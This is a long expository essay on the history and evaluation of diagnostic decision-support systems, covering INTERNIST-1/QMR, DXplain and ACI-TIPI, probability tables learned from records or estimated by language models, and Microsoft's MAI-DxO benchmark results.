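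Heathfield describes an experiment that showed a similar conflict. Researchers compared two ways of diagnosing a patient from a database of earlier cases. One method found the most similar past patients, whom the doctor could look up and compare with the new patient. The other, simple Bayes, was more accurate but gave the doctor less to inspect. A combination of the two was no more accurate than simple Bayes. Its developers said it was easier to check, but Heathfield pointed out that they had not measured this.

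Users may also distrust a program because they can't easily tell what it covers. If a disease is missing from the program's list of diagnoses, the program may have rejected it or may not contain it at all. Van Ginneken saw this as a paradox, because doctors who know enough to be sure that a program covers the patient's problem hardly need its help to identify the problem, while other doctors can't judge how far to rely on the program. Textbooks don't raise this objection, because readers can see what is missing from them.

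There is less evidence about liability. Liu and colleagues wrote that the law expects a doctor to apply professional judgement to a program's advice, and that developers had neglected such legal and ethical questions. But decision-support programs were exempt from regulation in 2006, so regulators had not been blocking them. Few of the doctors surveyed in the eight-hospital trial objected to the computer on principle. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced hospital managers more than doctors, but nobody seems to have counted the programs rejected for that reason.

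### Upkeep and the end of research money

Upkeep of the knowledge base is the rival explanation closest to the usual one, because both concern the work of supplying medical knowledge. Miller estimates that the INTERNIST-1 and QMR knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years by 2010. He reports that a contributor writing one disease profile read textbooks and 50 to 250 journal articles, which typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. A group led by Jack Myers then reviewed the profile. At that pace, QMR's 623 profiles would have required roughly 25 to 50 person-years before anyone revised them.

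Much of this relied on published cases rather than ordinary elicitation from experts. Myers had a photographic memory and a reputation as the best diagnostician in the country, but he would list a finding under a disease only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. The frequencies also came from published cases. For example, a finding present in 15 of 31 patients suggested a frequency of 3, or about half. Only the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior clinicians.

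The profiles then needed continual revision. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of a disease's findings change each year, a low rate because the signs of an untreated disease change slowly even when treatments change fast. With an average of 85 findings per profile, that would still mean about 500 to 1,600 changes a year across QMR. The team also reran its standard cases every two or three years to check that new entries had not made the diagnoses worse, and it reviewed the literature on each disease every five to ten years.

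Harry Pople's attempt to improve INTERNIST-1 shows how quickly this work could grow. The program could not represent the order in which symptoms appeared. It could record abdominal pain as acute or chronic, but not that the pain of appendicitis typically starts near the navel and moves to the lower right hours later. Pople designed a successor that would handle time, severity and anatomy. Myers gave up on supplying its knowledge, remarking that he had spent ten years on INTERNIST-1 and did not have another hundred left. Published studies seldom described the course of a disease in enough detail, so he could not have looked up most of that knowledge. This is the clearest case of a knowledge-acquisition bottleneck stopping a program, but the missing knowledge was about how diseases develop over time, and a simpler way of eliciting probabilities would not have provided it.

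Van Ginneken was more favourable to the usual explanation. She wrote that collecting the facts about each disease was a big task and that collecting and maintaining the numbers was a bigger one. The INTERNIST-1 records don't support that, since the same reading produced both the list of findings and the frequencies. But she was probably right that research groups could rarely afford the upkeep, which she thought professional organisations should take over.

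Research agencies also stop paying for a program once it works, because they fund new ideas and count the yearly revision of a finished knowledge base as "ongoing development". Miller saw three ways for a program to survive after that: its home institution could support it, its developers could release it freely and rely on small maintenance fees, or a company could sell it. Fred Masarie took the third route with QMR, leaving the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to found a company that marketed it. First Databank, a Hearst Corporation subsidiary, bought the company a year or two later, and QMR was off the market by 2010.

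Nori and colleagues' phrase "detailed, expert-curated data" is broad enough to include all this work. QMR's history supports the usual explanation to some extent if that explanation refers to the whole effort of keeping medical knowledge correct, but very little if it refers to the effort of getting probabilities from experts.

### DXplain and a permanent home

Unlike QMR, DXplain had the continued support of its institution. It comes from Massachusetts General Hospital's Laboratory of Computer Science, founded by G. Octo Barnett, who collaborated with Gorry in the 1960s. A user enters findings and receives a ranked list of diseases. For each disease, the program stores how often a finding occurs and how strongly it suggests the diagnosis, much as INTERNIST-1 did. Editors maintain these numbers, and the program combines them using what the review *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies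 on Electronic Medical Records* calls a pseudo-probability algorithm.

According to the same review, hospitals in the United States have used DXplain widely since 1986. The National Library of Medicine says the program is regularly updated and lists students, researchers and practitioners among its users. Mediformatica's *AI Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reported, under DXplain's name, that in 2025 researchers at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes Massachusetts General, were still comparing established diagnostic software with newer AI.

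The program's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis in 33 per cent of 117 test cases reported in *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*, so exceptional accuracy does not explain why it has lasted. It can still be useful, because a diagnosis further down the list can be a helpful reminder to a doctor.

DXplain is a counterexample to the claim that reliance on expert-supplied numbers always prevents adoption, since one laboratory has curated its numbers for decades. Its users also have to type in findings, so that requirement does not always prevent adoption either. But a hospital can subscribe to a program that its doctors seldom open. *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool* (2021) still described diagnostic programs as a class that clinicians did not use routinely. DXplain seems to have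 survived as a reference and a teaching aid, for which a few minutes of typing matter less than they do on a busy ward.

### ACI-TIPI and the electrocardiograph

ACI-TIPI, the Acute Cardiac Ischemia Time-Insensitive Predictive Instrument, has a much narrower purpose. Acute cardiac ischaemia is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks and unstable angina. About six million Americans a year came to emergency departments with symptoms that suggested it, and most did not have it. A patient wrongly sent home may die, so doctors admitted many people with healthy hearts to coronary care units.

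The instrument gives the probability that a patient has ischaemia. It uses the patient's age and sex, whether there is pain in the chest or left arm, whether that pain is the main complaint, and several features of the electrocardiogram. Researchers at the New England Medical Center in Boston fitted the formula to the records of earlier patients. It is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding and converts the sum to a probability:

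P(ischaemia) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = starting value + the weights of the findings present

With invented weights, a starting value of −2.2 gives a probability of 0.10. If chest pain as the main complaint adds 1.0 and an abnormal electrocardiogram adds 1.5, s becomes 0.3 and the probability 0.57. The computer fits all the weights together to the earlier patients' outcomes, so the developers did not need any probabilities from experts. A finding that mostly repeats another gets a small weight, so the formula largely avoids the double counting that occurs in simple Bayes.

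Developers still had to get the probability to the doctor. In a trial on nearly 6,000 patients, a forerunner of ACI-TIPI cut unnecessary admissions to coronary care by 30 per cent. But doctors needed a calculator to use it, and one of the researchers said in *Predictive instrument aids triage in ED* (2002) that nobody wanted to carry one. The team tried a chart on the emergency department wall, but staff pinned other things over it. In 1993 manufacturers built ACI-TIPI into the electrocardiograph. The machine already had the tracing and the patient's details, and it printed the probability at the top of the page.

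Selker and colleagues (1998), in *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, tested this version on 10,689 patients in ten hospitals. The machines printed the probability only during some periods.

| Patients | What the doctors did | Without the probability | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ischaemia, in hospitals with many coronary care beds and few monitored beds elsewhere | Admitted to coronary care | 15% | 12% |
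| | Sent home | 49% | 52% |
| Seen by residents without supervision, all hospitals | Admitted to coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| | Sent home | 45% | 56% |
| Stable angina, in hospitals with many coronary care beds | Admitted to coronary care | 26% | 13% |
| | Sent home | 20% | 22% |

The change in the first group was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but the changes in the other two were. Among patients who did have a heart attack or unstable angina, doctors admitted 96 per cent to a suitable unit whether or not they had the probability. Selker and colleagues estimated that widespread use could prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospital admissions a year in the United States.

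By 2002 hospitals could buy the software for most emergency department electrocardiographs, at about $1,000. Its numbers came from patients rather than experts and it required almost no extra data entry, so its success fits the usual explanation and the rival one equally well. The forerunner helps to separate the two explanations, because it also got its numbers from patients and had done well in a large trial, but did not catch on while doctors had to do the calculation themselves. The comparison isn't perfect, because the formula changed along with the method of delivery, but expert-supplied probabilities can't have been the obstacle for either version.

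Part of the benefit may not have required the calculated probability. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, gave residents at a 100-bed rural hospital cards with the forerunner's probabilities and took the cards away in alternate weeks. Their trial failed because the residents' admission decisions had already improved after someone explained the tool to them, before they began using it. The Leeds clinicians had also improved before they could act on the computer's answers.

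Doctors can miss a probability even when the electrocardiograph prints it automatically. In *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals* (2006), Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues report testing ACI-TIPI on 1,861 patients in rural Colorado, switching the probability on and off in alternate months. Diagnostic accuracy was 89.0 per cent with it and 86.8 per cent without, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15), and doctors sent about the same share of patients home. These doctors were already accurate, which left little room for improvement. Also, the newest version of the software printed the probability on a second sheet, and on several occasions the doctor saw only the first.

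## Probabilities taken from hospital records and language models

The developers of ACI-TIPI fitted one formula to the records of past patients to answer one question. Filling a table for hundreds of diseases this way takes far more computer-searchable records, which some hospitals had by the 2010s.

### Links learned from emergency records

Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, used the notes and diagnosis codes from 273,174 visits to one Boston emergency department. They took a list of 156 diseases and 491 symptoms from a health database that Google had compiled with physicians' help. Their program searched the notes for each name and its synonyms, skipping negated mentions such as "no fever". It then fitted a noisy-OR network to the combinations it found. In this kind of network, each disease has its own chance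 of causing each symptom.

A physician rated the suggested links without knowing which method had produced them. With the threshold set to find 60 per cent of the correct links, 85 per cent of the links suggested by the noisy-OR network were correct, counting links to symptoms that a disease rarely causes as correct. Simple Bayes did somewhat worse. For example, it linked shingles to bone loss because old people often have both. Noisy-OR partly avoids this mistake because it models all of a patient's diseases together.

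The physician judged the links but not their strengths, some of which are strange. For appendicitis, the network gives pain a strength of 0.88, abdominal pain 0.36, fever 0.10 and pain in the right lower abdomen 0.03, although nearly everyone with appendicitis has abdominal pain. The figures presumably reflect how often notes contained each exact phrase, since the program would not have counted abdominal pain if a nurse wrote only "pain". The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease had so many spellings that the program found it fewer than ten times and dropped it. The program dropped about a third of Google's symptoms for the same reason.

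Better text processing could fix the spellings, but it can't recover findings that nobody wrote down. Doctors ask about a symptom when they suspect a disease that causes it. Suppose half of the patients with tuberculosis and half of those with lymphoma have night sweats. If doctors ask 80 per cent of the tuberculosis patients about them but only 40 per cent of the lymphoma patients, the records will show night sweats in 40 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. A program that learns from these records will double the odds of tuberculosis against lymphoma whenever a patient reports night sweats, although the symptom doesn't distinguish between the two diseases. More records of the same kind would make the estimated ratio more precise but wouldn't correct it.

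The disease rates were also specific to the department. Multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease, which Google's database lists as rare, appeared very often, while nail fungus hardly appeared. Priors estimated from these patients would mislead a family doctor. Rotmensch and colleagues saw this dependence on local data as an advantage, since any hospital could fit the network to its own patients. Refitting would have solved part of the problem the Leeds program had when it moved to London, but only for hospitals with enough searchable records.

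### Patients generated by an expert system

Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from the experts*, avoided the gaps in real records by simulating patients from a descendant of the INTERNIST-1 and QMR knowledge base. The simulator picked a disease and then added findings according to the frequencies in that disease's profile. It produced 400,000 patients across 250 diseases. The team trained neural networks on most of these patients and tested the networks on the rest.

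| Method | Correct disease ranked first, with laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expert system's own scoring | 90% | 71% |
| Simple Bayes, from the same profiles | 94% | 82% |
| Neural network trained with laboratory results | 99% | 58% |
| Neural network trained without them | 46% | 92% |

A neural network did best when the test patients had the same kinds of findings as the training patients, and did badly otherwise. This is a drawback in sequential diagnosis, where most results are missing at the start. Simple Bayes handles missing findings by leaving them out of the multiplication.

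The experiment couldn't detect errors in the expert profiles, because the test patients came from the same simulator. When Ravuri and colleagues added seven diseases from the discharge notes of real intensive-care patients, the network ranked the correct disease first in only 63 per cent of those patients. They blamed noisy labels, since these patients often have several diagnoses and the researchers had to pick one. With just two diseases that were easier to label, accuracy on the real patients was 99 per cent, but one was premature birth, which is hard to confuse with the adult diseases in the knowledge base.

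Later researchers have trained models on records without building a table. Levine, Santerre and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, turned the records of hospital patients with chest pain into sequences of tests, results and diagnoses. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next event. On average, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely events. Some predictions were easy because events recorded at the same moment appeared in a fixed, partly alphabetical order. The model learns which test doctors usually order next, which may not be the test with the highest value of information.

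Other researchers still build belief networks, but they divide the work differently from Pathfinder's builders. *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (2026) describes a network about radiosurgery. An algorithm produced the initial graph, one physician adjusted it and four more checked it. The probabilities came from patient data.

### Can a belief network represent dependent findings?

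Levine and colleagues argue that transformers are needed because Bayesian methods "often rely on pairwise likelihoods", each relating one test to one disease. They add that the usual assumption of conditional independence breaks down when a patient has several interacting conditions. This is a fair criticism of simple Bayes, but it doesn't apply to belief networks in general. A belief network defines the probability of any combination of values as a product:

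P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and they can include other findings. Suppose half of the patients with some infection have a fever, and 60 per cent of those with a fever have chills, as do 5 per cent of those without. Overall, 32.5 per cent of the infected patients have chills. Simple Bayes multiplies the two overall rates and puts the probability of having both at 0.5 × 0.325 ≈ 0.16. A network with an arrow from fever to chills gives the correct figure, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If every variable has arrows from all the variables before it, the formula becomes the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution without assuming independence.

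A transformer that predicts each event from all earlier ones uses the same chain rule, but it calculates each conditional probability from its trained weights, whereas a belief network looks it up in a table. The real difficulty for belief networks is that these tables grow quickly as arrows are added, and computing time can too. Levine, Santerre and colleagues (2025) come closer to this view in a follow-up paper, *PRISM-Consult*. They accept that graphical models such as QMR-DT "formalize comorbidity and conditional dependence" but object that the calculations become impractical at realistic scale.

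### Asking a language model to fill in the table

A language model can answer the questions that Nathwani spent 40 hours on. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues tested this on 80 published belief networks from medicine, engineering, business and other fields. They gave the models each network's graph and a description of its variables, and asked for the probabilities in two ways. In the first, they asked about each value separately, such as how probable lung cancer is in a smoker, and then rescaled the answers to add up to 1. In the second, they asked for all the values at once.

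They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the published probabilities p and the model's estimates q:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when an estimate matches the true probability and is large for overconfident estimates. If the true probability of a yes/no finding is 0.80, the divergence is 0.09 for an estimate of 0.60, 0.19 for 0.50 and 0.43 for 0.99.

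GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other non-reasoning models, all since replaced by newer ones, did better than giving every value the same probability. Asking about one value at a time usually worked best. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Reading off the probability that the model assigned to "true" as its next word, instead of asking it for an estimate, gave the worst results, worse even than random numbers. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) also distinguishes next-word probability from the probability of a disease before testing.

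Beating an even guess is a low standard for a medical program. The estimates were more useful as a starting point to combine with data. If the model's estimate is q, and c of n patients have the finding, the combined probability is:

p = (α × q + c) ÷ (α + n)

The constant α sets how many imaginary patients the model's estimate counts as. If α is 10, the estimate is 0.70, and 12 of 30 patients have the finding, the result is (7 + 12) ÷ 40 = 0.475. Adding GPT-4o's estimates helped most when there were 3 to 30 data samples. It still helped slightly with 1,000, because some rare combinations of parent values never appeared in the data. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best.

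Nafar and colleagues also used the combined tables to classify cases in nine data sets, only some of them medical. With ten training cases and a graph learned from the data, the model's estimates raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all the training cases, the score rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

The published networks were available online, so the language models' training data may have included some of the answers. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of the Leeds experiment of 1972, which tested the same program once with clinicians' estimates and once with survey data. A fair test of language models would add a version with the model's estimates and run all three on real patients.

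### Probabilities before and after a test

Researchers have compared language models with clinicians on a simpler task, estimating the probability of a disease before and after one test. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five cases from an earlier survey of 553 clinicians. GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' before the test and after a negative result, but its advantage was less consistent after a positive result.

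The case of suspected heart disease suggests why. GPT-4's median estimate was 3 per cent before a stress test, within the reference range of 1 to 4, and 69 per cent after a positive result, compared with a reference range of 2 to 11. These medians imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 70, while the reference figures imply a factor of only 2 or 3. The clinicians' medians, 10 and 70 per cent, imply a factor of about 21. In another case, which supplied the figures needed for the calculation, GPT-4 correctly answered 2 per cent, while the typical clinician said 95. So GPT-4 could apply Bayes' theorem when given the numbers, but without them it greatly overestimated how much a positive stress test raised the probability of heart disease.

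A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the same cases. It performed much like GPT-4, except that its estimates for the stress test were closer to the reference range. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports that current models scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. Multiple-choice scores don't measure how far off a probability estimate is, so they don't show whether current models are well calibrated.

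### Hybrids of a language model and a belief network

If a language model knows medicine but misjudges how much a result should change a probability, a separate program can do the arithmetic. Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MoBayes*, divide the work like this:

1. The patient answers a question in ordinary words. The language model turns the answer into a finding, with a label for how sure the patient sounds.
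2. A simple-Bayes program updates the probability of each disease, giving hedged answers less weight.
3. If one disease has passed a set threshold, the program gives its diagnosis. If it has run out of questions, it declines to give one.
4. Otherwise the program picks the question likely to remove the most uncertainty, looking one step ahead, and the language model puts it into words.

This method is close to Gorry's 1967 cycle, but it uses a language model instead of keyboard codes and assigns no costs to tests or errors. The language model is not given the probabilities during the cycle. It can also fill in the probability table beforehand, first listing the findings for each disease and then estimating how often each finding occurs in that disease.

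MoBayes was right in 76 per cent of 50 exam-style cases with a simulated patient, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano both to supply its table of probabilities and to handle the conversation. The much larger GPT-5.4, working alone, was right in 60 per cent. On 100 such cases, however, MoBayes was right in 70 per cent, while a system of cooperating agents using the same small model was right in 80 per cent. In another experiment, one large model both filled in the table and generated the test patients, so any error about a disease was likely to appear in both and go unnoticed.

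MoBayes makes the independence assumption that Levine and colleagues criticise. Kesmen and colleagues say that richer models would fit into the same system, but the number of questions for the language model would grow with the square of the number of findings. With 314 findings, there are 49,141 pairs to ask about, and the answers could differ for each disease.

In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash build a whole noisy-OR network for 49 diseases. The model extracted symptoms and risk factors from 144 patient profiles, then found a reference page for each disease from sources such as Britain's National Health Service. It kept the links between diseases and these findings that the pages supported, and estimated the strength of each link.

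The patients were synthetic, from a collection called DDXPlus, so Saley and colleagues could learn a second network from a million of them and use it as a benchmark. For the links between diseases and symptoms, Gemini's estimates diverged from this benchmark by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.50 for evenly spread random numbers and 0.41 for random numbers from a fitted bell curve. Saley and colleagues treat this as support for the estimates, but the support is weak because Gemini did only slightly better than a method that used no information about any particular disease.

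They then let two small language models interview simulated patients, replacing parts of Gemini's network with parts of the yardstick.

| Network available to the small model | Correct disease ranked first, Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 37% |
| Built entirely by Gemini | 47% | 48% |
| List of findings from the yardstick, the rest by Gemini | 47% | 47% |
| Findings and links from the yardstick, numbers by Gemini | 59% | 57% |
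| Entirely from the yardstick | 62% | 63% |

Better links added 10 to 12 percentage points and better numbers added another 3 to 6, though the order in which they were replaced may have affected how much each added. Saley and colleagues describe the numbers as harder to obtain than the links, but Gemini's errors in the links seem to have done more damage.

Gemini's network was also badly overconfident. Saley and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the probability of its leading diagnosis and the outcome, counted as 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. The network scored 0.39, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every leading diagnosis a probability of 0.50. One likely cause is that they gave every symptom the same leak probability, 0.001, which is the chance of the symptom occurring without a disease in the network to explain it. A single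 symptom that a disease didn't explain could then nearly rule that disease out. Very small leak probabilities had harmed QMR-DT too.

Flattening all the probabilities with a single fitted constant improved the score to 0.22. But the leading diagnosis was right in 38 per cent of patients, and a program that gave it a probability of 0.38 every time would have scored 0.24. The correction therefore removed most of the overconfidence without making the probabilities very informative about individual patients.

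Large models gained nothing from the network. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked the correct disease first in 70 per cent of the DDXPlus patients on its own, and in 67 per cent with the network it had built. Even with the yardstick network, the small models did not reach 70 per cent. As language models improve, better diagnostic accuracy becomes a weaker reason to keep a probability table.

The two groups also disagree about what held back the older programs. Saley and colleagues say that clinical belief networks take a lot of work to build because experts must supply the structure and the probabilities. Kesmen and colleagues blame the need for coded input and write that "the bottleneck was *interfacing*, not *reasoning*". Both groups' systems use a language model to remove both obstacles, so their results can't show which one mattered more.

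### Checking a table that a language model filled in

People can still read and correct the table. In a sample consultation from Saley and colleagues, the network gives coughing up blood a probability of 36.3 per cent in tuberculosis and 90.4 per cent in pneumonia. The pneumonia figure is far too high and may be a slip, since it is identical to the one for coughing. With these figures, coughing up blood favours pneumonia over tuberculosis by 2.5 to 1. A doctor who noticed this could change the 90.4 to 10, and the same finding would then favour tuberculosis by 3.6 to 1. The correction would apply to every later patient without any retraining. If a language model's weights contained an equivalent mistake, there would be no single number the doctor could look up and change.

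Experts still have to check the numbers for mistakes, but they no longer have to supply them. Checking should be quicker when most entries are right. Rotmensch and colleagues estimated that a physician cleaning up their graph would reject fewer than two in ten of the suggested links. But a wrong probability, such as 0.60 where it should be 0.30, is harder to spot than a wrong link.

Anyone checking these probabilities also has little to compare them with. INTERNIST-1's builders could trace a frequency to published cases, and the Leeds group could go back to its survey forms. Saley and colleagues have a reference page behind each link, but Gemini itself estimated the link's strength. It also isn't always clear which patients such an estimate describes. Saley and colleagues could not compare Gemini's priors with those in the comparison data, because Gemini estimated how common each disease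 was in the general population, while the comparison data counted only people who were already ill.

Asking several models is a weak safeguard, because their errors may have a common cause. In the genetics test, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

*Counting Clues* (Pu, 2025) based diagnoses on frequencies in the text used to train a language model. This method answered 52.7 per cent of a set of diagnosis questions correctly, compared with 54.9 per cent for OLMo Instruct 7B, a small model trained on that text. These frequencies can be traced to their source, but they measure how often people write about a disease and a finding, which may differ from how often patients have them.

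Counts of real people are a better check where they exist. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) takes its reference probabilities for diabetes from a large American health survey, using only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 100 respondents. Few rare diseases have such counts, which is why the Dutch group had to question two specialists about cancer of the oesophagus. A language model's estimates for such a disease would be as hard to verify as the specialists' were.

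## MAI-DxO and sequential diagnosis by language models

A language model can also diagnose without a probability table, using its training to select the diseases that fit the findings so far and the next question. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) works this way. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), medical AI models typically examine all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, as the Bayesian programs of the early 1960s did. MAI-DxO instead starts from a few facts, requests more and decides when to stop, which is the task Gorry gave his program in 1967.

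### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from the same Massachusetts General Hospital series that INTERNIST-1's builders used for their 1982 evaluation.

Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding beside a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or program under test can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. Software does the rest:

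- A gatekeeper, played by OpenAI's o4-mini model, has the full case, including the diagnosis. It reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question or order, and it refuses vague requests and gives no interpretations.
- A judge, played by OpenAI's o3, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
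- A cost estimator matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price in a large American health system's 2023 list. It charges $300 for each round of questions, as for a visit to a doctor.

Physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the judge on only five. In four of those, they thought the judge was too strict.

### Five roles for one model

MAI-DxO instructs a single language model to play five doctors who debate what to do next. Three of them do jobs that older programs did by calculation.

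| Role | Task | Counterpart in the older programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding | Bayes' theorem and a probability table |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases | Value of information |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little | The cost subtracted from a test's value |
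| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contrary evidence and for tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis | None |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent | A fixed vocabulary of findings |

A language model can anchor on its first diagnosis, as a doctor can. A Bayesian program did not need a Dr. Challenger to guard against this, because it applied every finding to every disease in its table.

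Dr. Hypothesis has instructions to update its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", but the model has no stored priors or conditional probabilities to multiply. Dr. Test-Chooser likewise states in words that a test would separate two diseases, without averaging over the possible results. Only costs are estimated separately, by an optional budget tracker that is another call to a language model. It gives a price for each proposed test and the total so far, and the panel can then cancel tests.

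One transcript involves a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. Nori and colleagues ran the model on her case the day the journal published it, so the model could not have learned the answer from the article.

1. MAI-DxO asks 15 questions in three rounds, about the woman's symptoms, medicines, family and earlier scans.
2. It ranks three possibilities: IgG4-related disease (an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring), Erdheim-Chester disease (a rare build-up of scavenger cells) and lymphoma. It orders a test for the antibody IgG4, which is cheap and would strongly support the leading disease if the level were high, along with other inexpensive blood tests.
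3. The IgG4 level is normal. Erdheim-Chester disease moves up to first place and IgG4-related disease drops to third.
4. MAI-DxO orders a needle biopsy, X-rays of the legs and a test for a mutation. All three results support Erdheim-Chester disease, which is the correct diagnosis.

The normal antibody level changed the ranking in the right direction, but the transcript contains no probabilities before or after the result, so a reader can't tell whether it lowered the probability of IgG4-related disease by the right amount. A Pathfinder user could have looked at the stored probabilities.

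MAI-DxO also has no equivalent of Gorry's matrix, which stored the loss from every misdiagnosis. It may give its diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.90, and a patient has a harmless condition with probability 0.92 and a treatable cancer with probability 0.08. Missing the cancer carries a loss of 100, treating for it needlessly a loss of 10, and a test that would distinguish the two conditions with certainty a loss of 2. Stopping now has an expected loss of 8, so Gorry's rule would order the test, for a net value of 6. A rule based on certainty alone would stop. The language model might still mention the danger of cancer and continue testing, but it has no stored utilities that would require this.

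### Results in the 2025 preprint

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians used the same gatekeeper but could not consult search engines, textbooks or language models. The team tested the language models on all 304 cases but the physicians on only the 56 most recent, which it had kept aside while developing MAI-DxO.

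| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheapest setting reported | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of the results, reported that MAI-DxO was accurate in up to 85 per cent of cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, and was more cost-effective than they were. The 85 per cent came from the most expensive setting, which cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians. The setting that cost less than the physicians was right in 79.9 per cent of cases, still four times their rate.

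Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy came from o3 itself. Without a budget limit, the panel cut o3's costs by a statistically significant 40 per cent and raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, which was not significant. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With o3 alone, the workup focused on an antibiotic as the possible cause, included a brain scan and an EEG, and ended in the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, it included a question about hand sanitiser and a laboratory test that confirmed the patient's answer, and cost $795. Nori and colleagues thought that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases under consideration, rather than those that would remove the most uncertainty per dollar. MAI-DxO therefore saved a good deal of money with only a rough, verbal idea of the value of information.

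On the 56 recent cases, MAI-DxO with o3 was right 83.9 per cent of the time whether it ordered tests one at a time or in batches, but ordering them one at a time reduced the average cost from $5,084 to $3,991. Nori and colleagues still used batches for their main results, because doctors usually run several blood tests together to spare the patient discomfort and waiting.

The physicians solved 20 per cent of the cases working alone at a text interface, without reference materials, for an average of 12 minutes per case. Their score therefore doesn't measure how often hospitals solve such cases. In INTERNIST-1's evaluation, the hospital's own clinicians, who had examined the patients, made more than half of the major diagnoses definitively. Nori and colleagues accept that generalists would refer many of these patients to specialists, and ask whether it is fairer to compare such a program with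 one doctor or a whole hospital team.

### The version published in *Science*

Nori and colleagues published their study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced it the same day. This time some physicians could use reference materials, and the study included a second set of cases more typical of an emergency department. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results.

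| | Very hard cases from the journal | Emergency cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% |
| Physicians without reference materials | 22% | not reported |

Reference materials raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 points, so barring physicians from using them in 2025 had exaggerated MAI-DxO's lead. MAI-DxO still led by 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the emergency cases.

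The emergency cases came from anonymised hospital records, according to *SDBench*, the website where Nori, Daswani and colleagues released the benchmark's code. The records belong to a collection called MIMIC. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection's emergency data as covering about 425,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019.

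The newer models accounted for most of the performance here too. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, compares several models with and without the panel.

| Model and cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, hard cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, hard cases | 72% | almost 87% |
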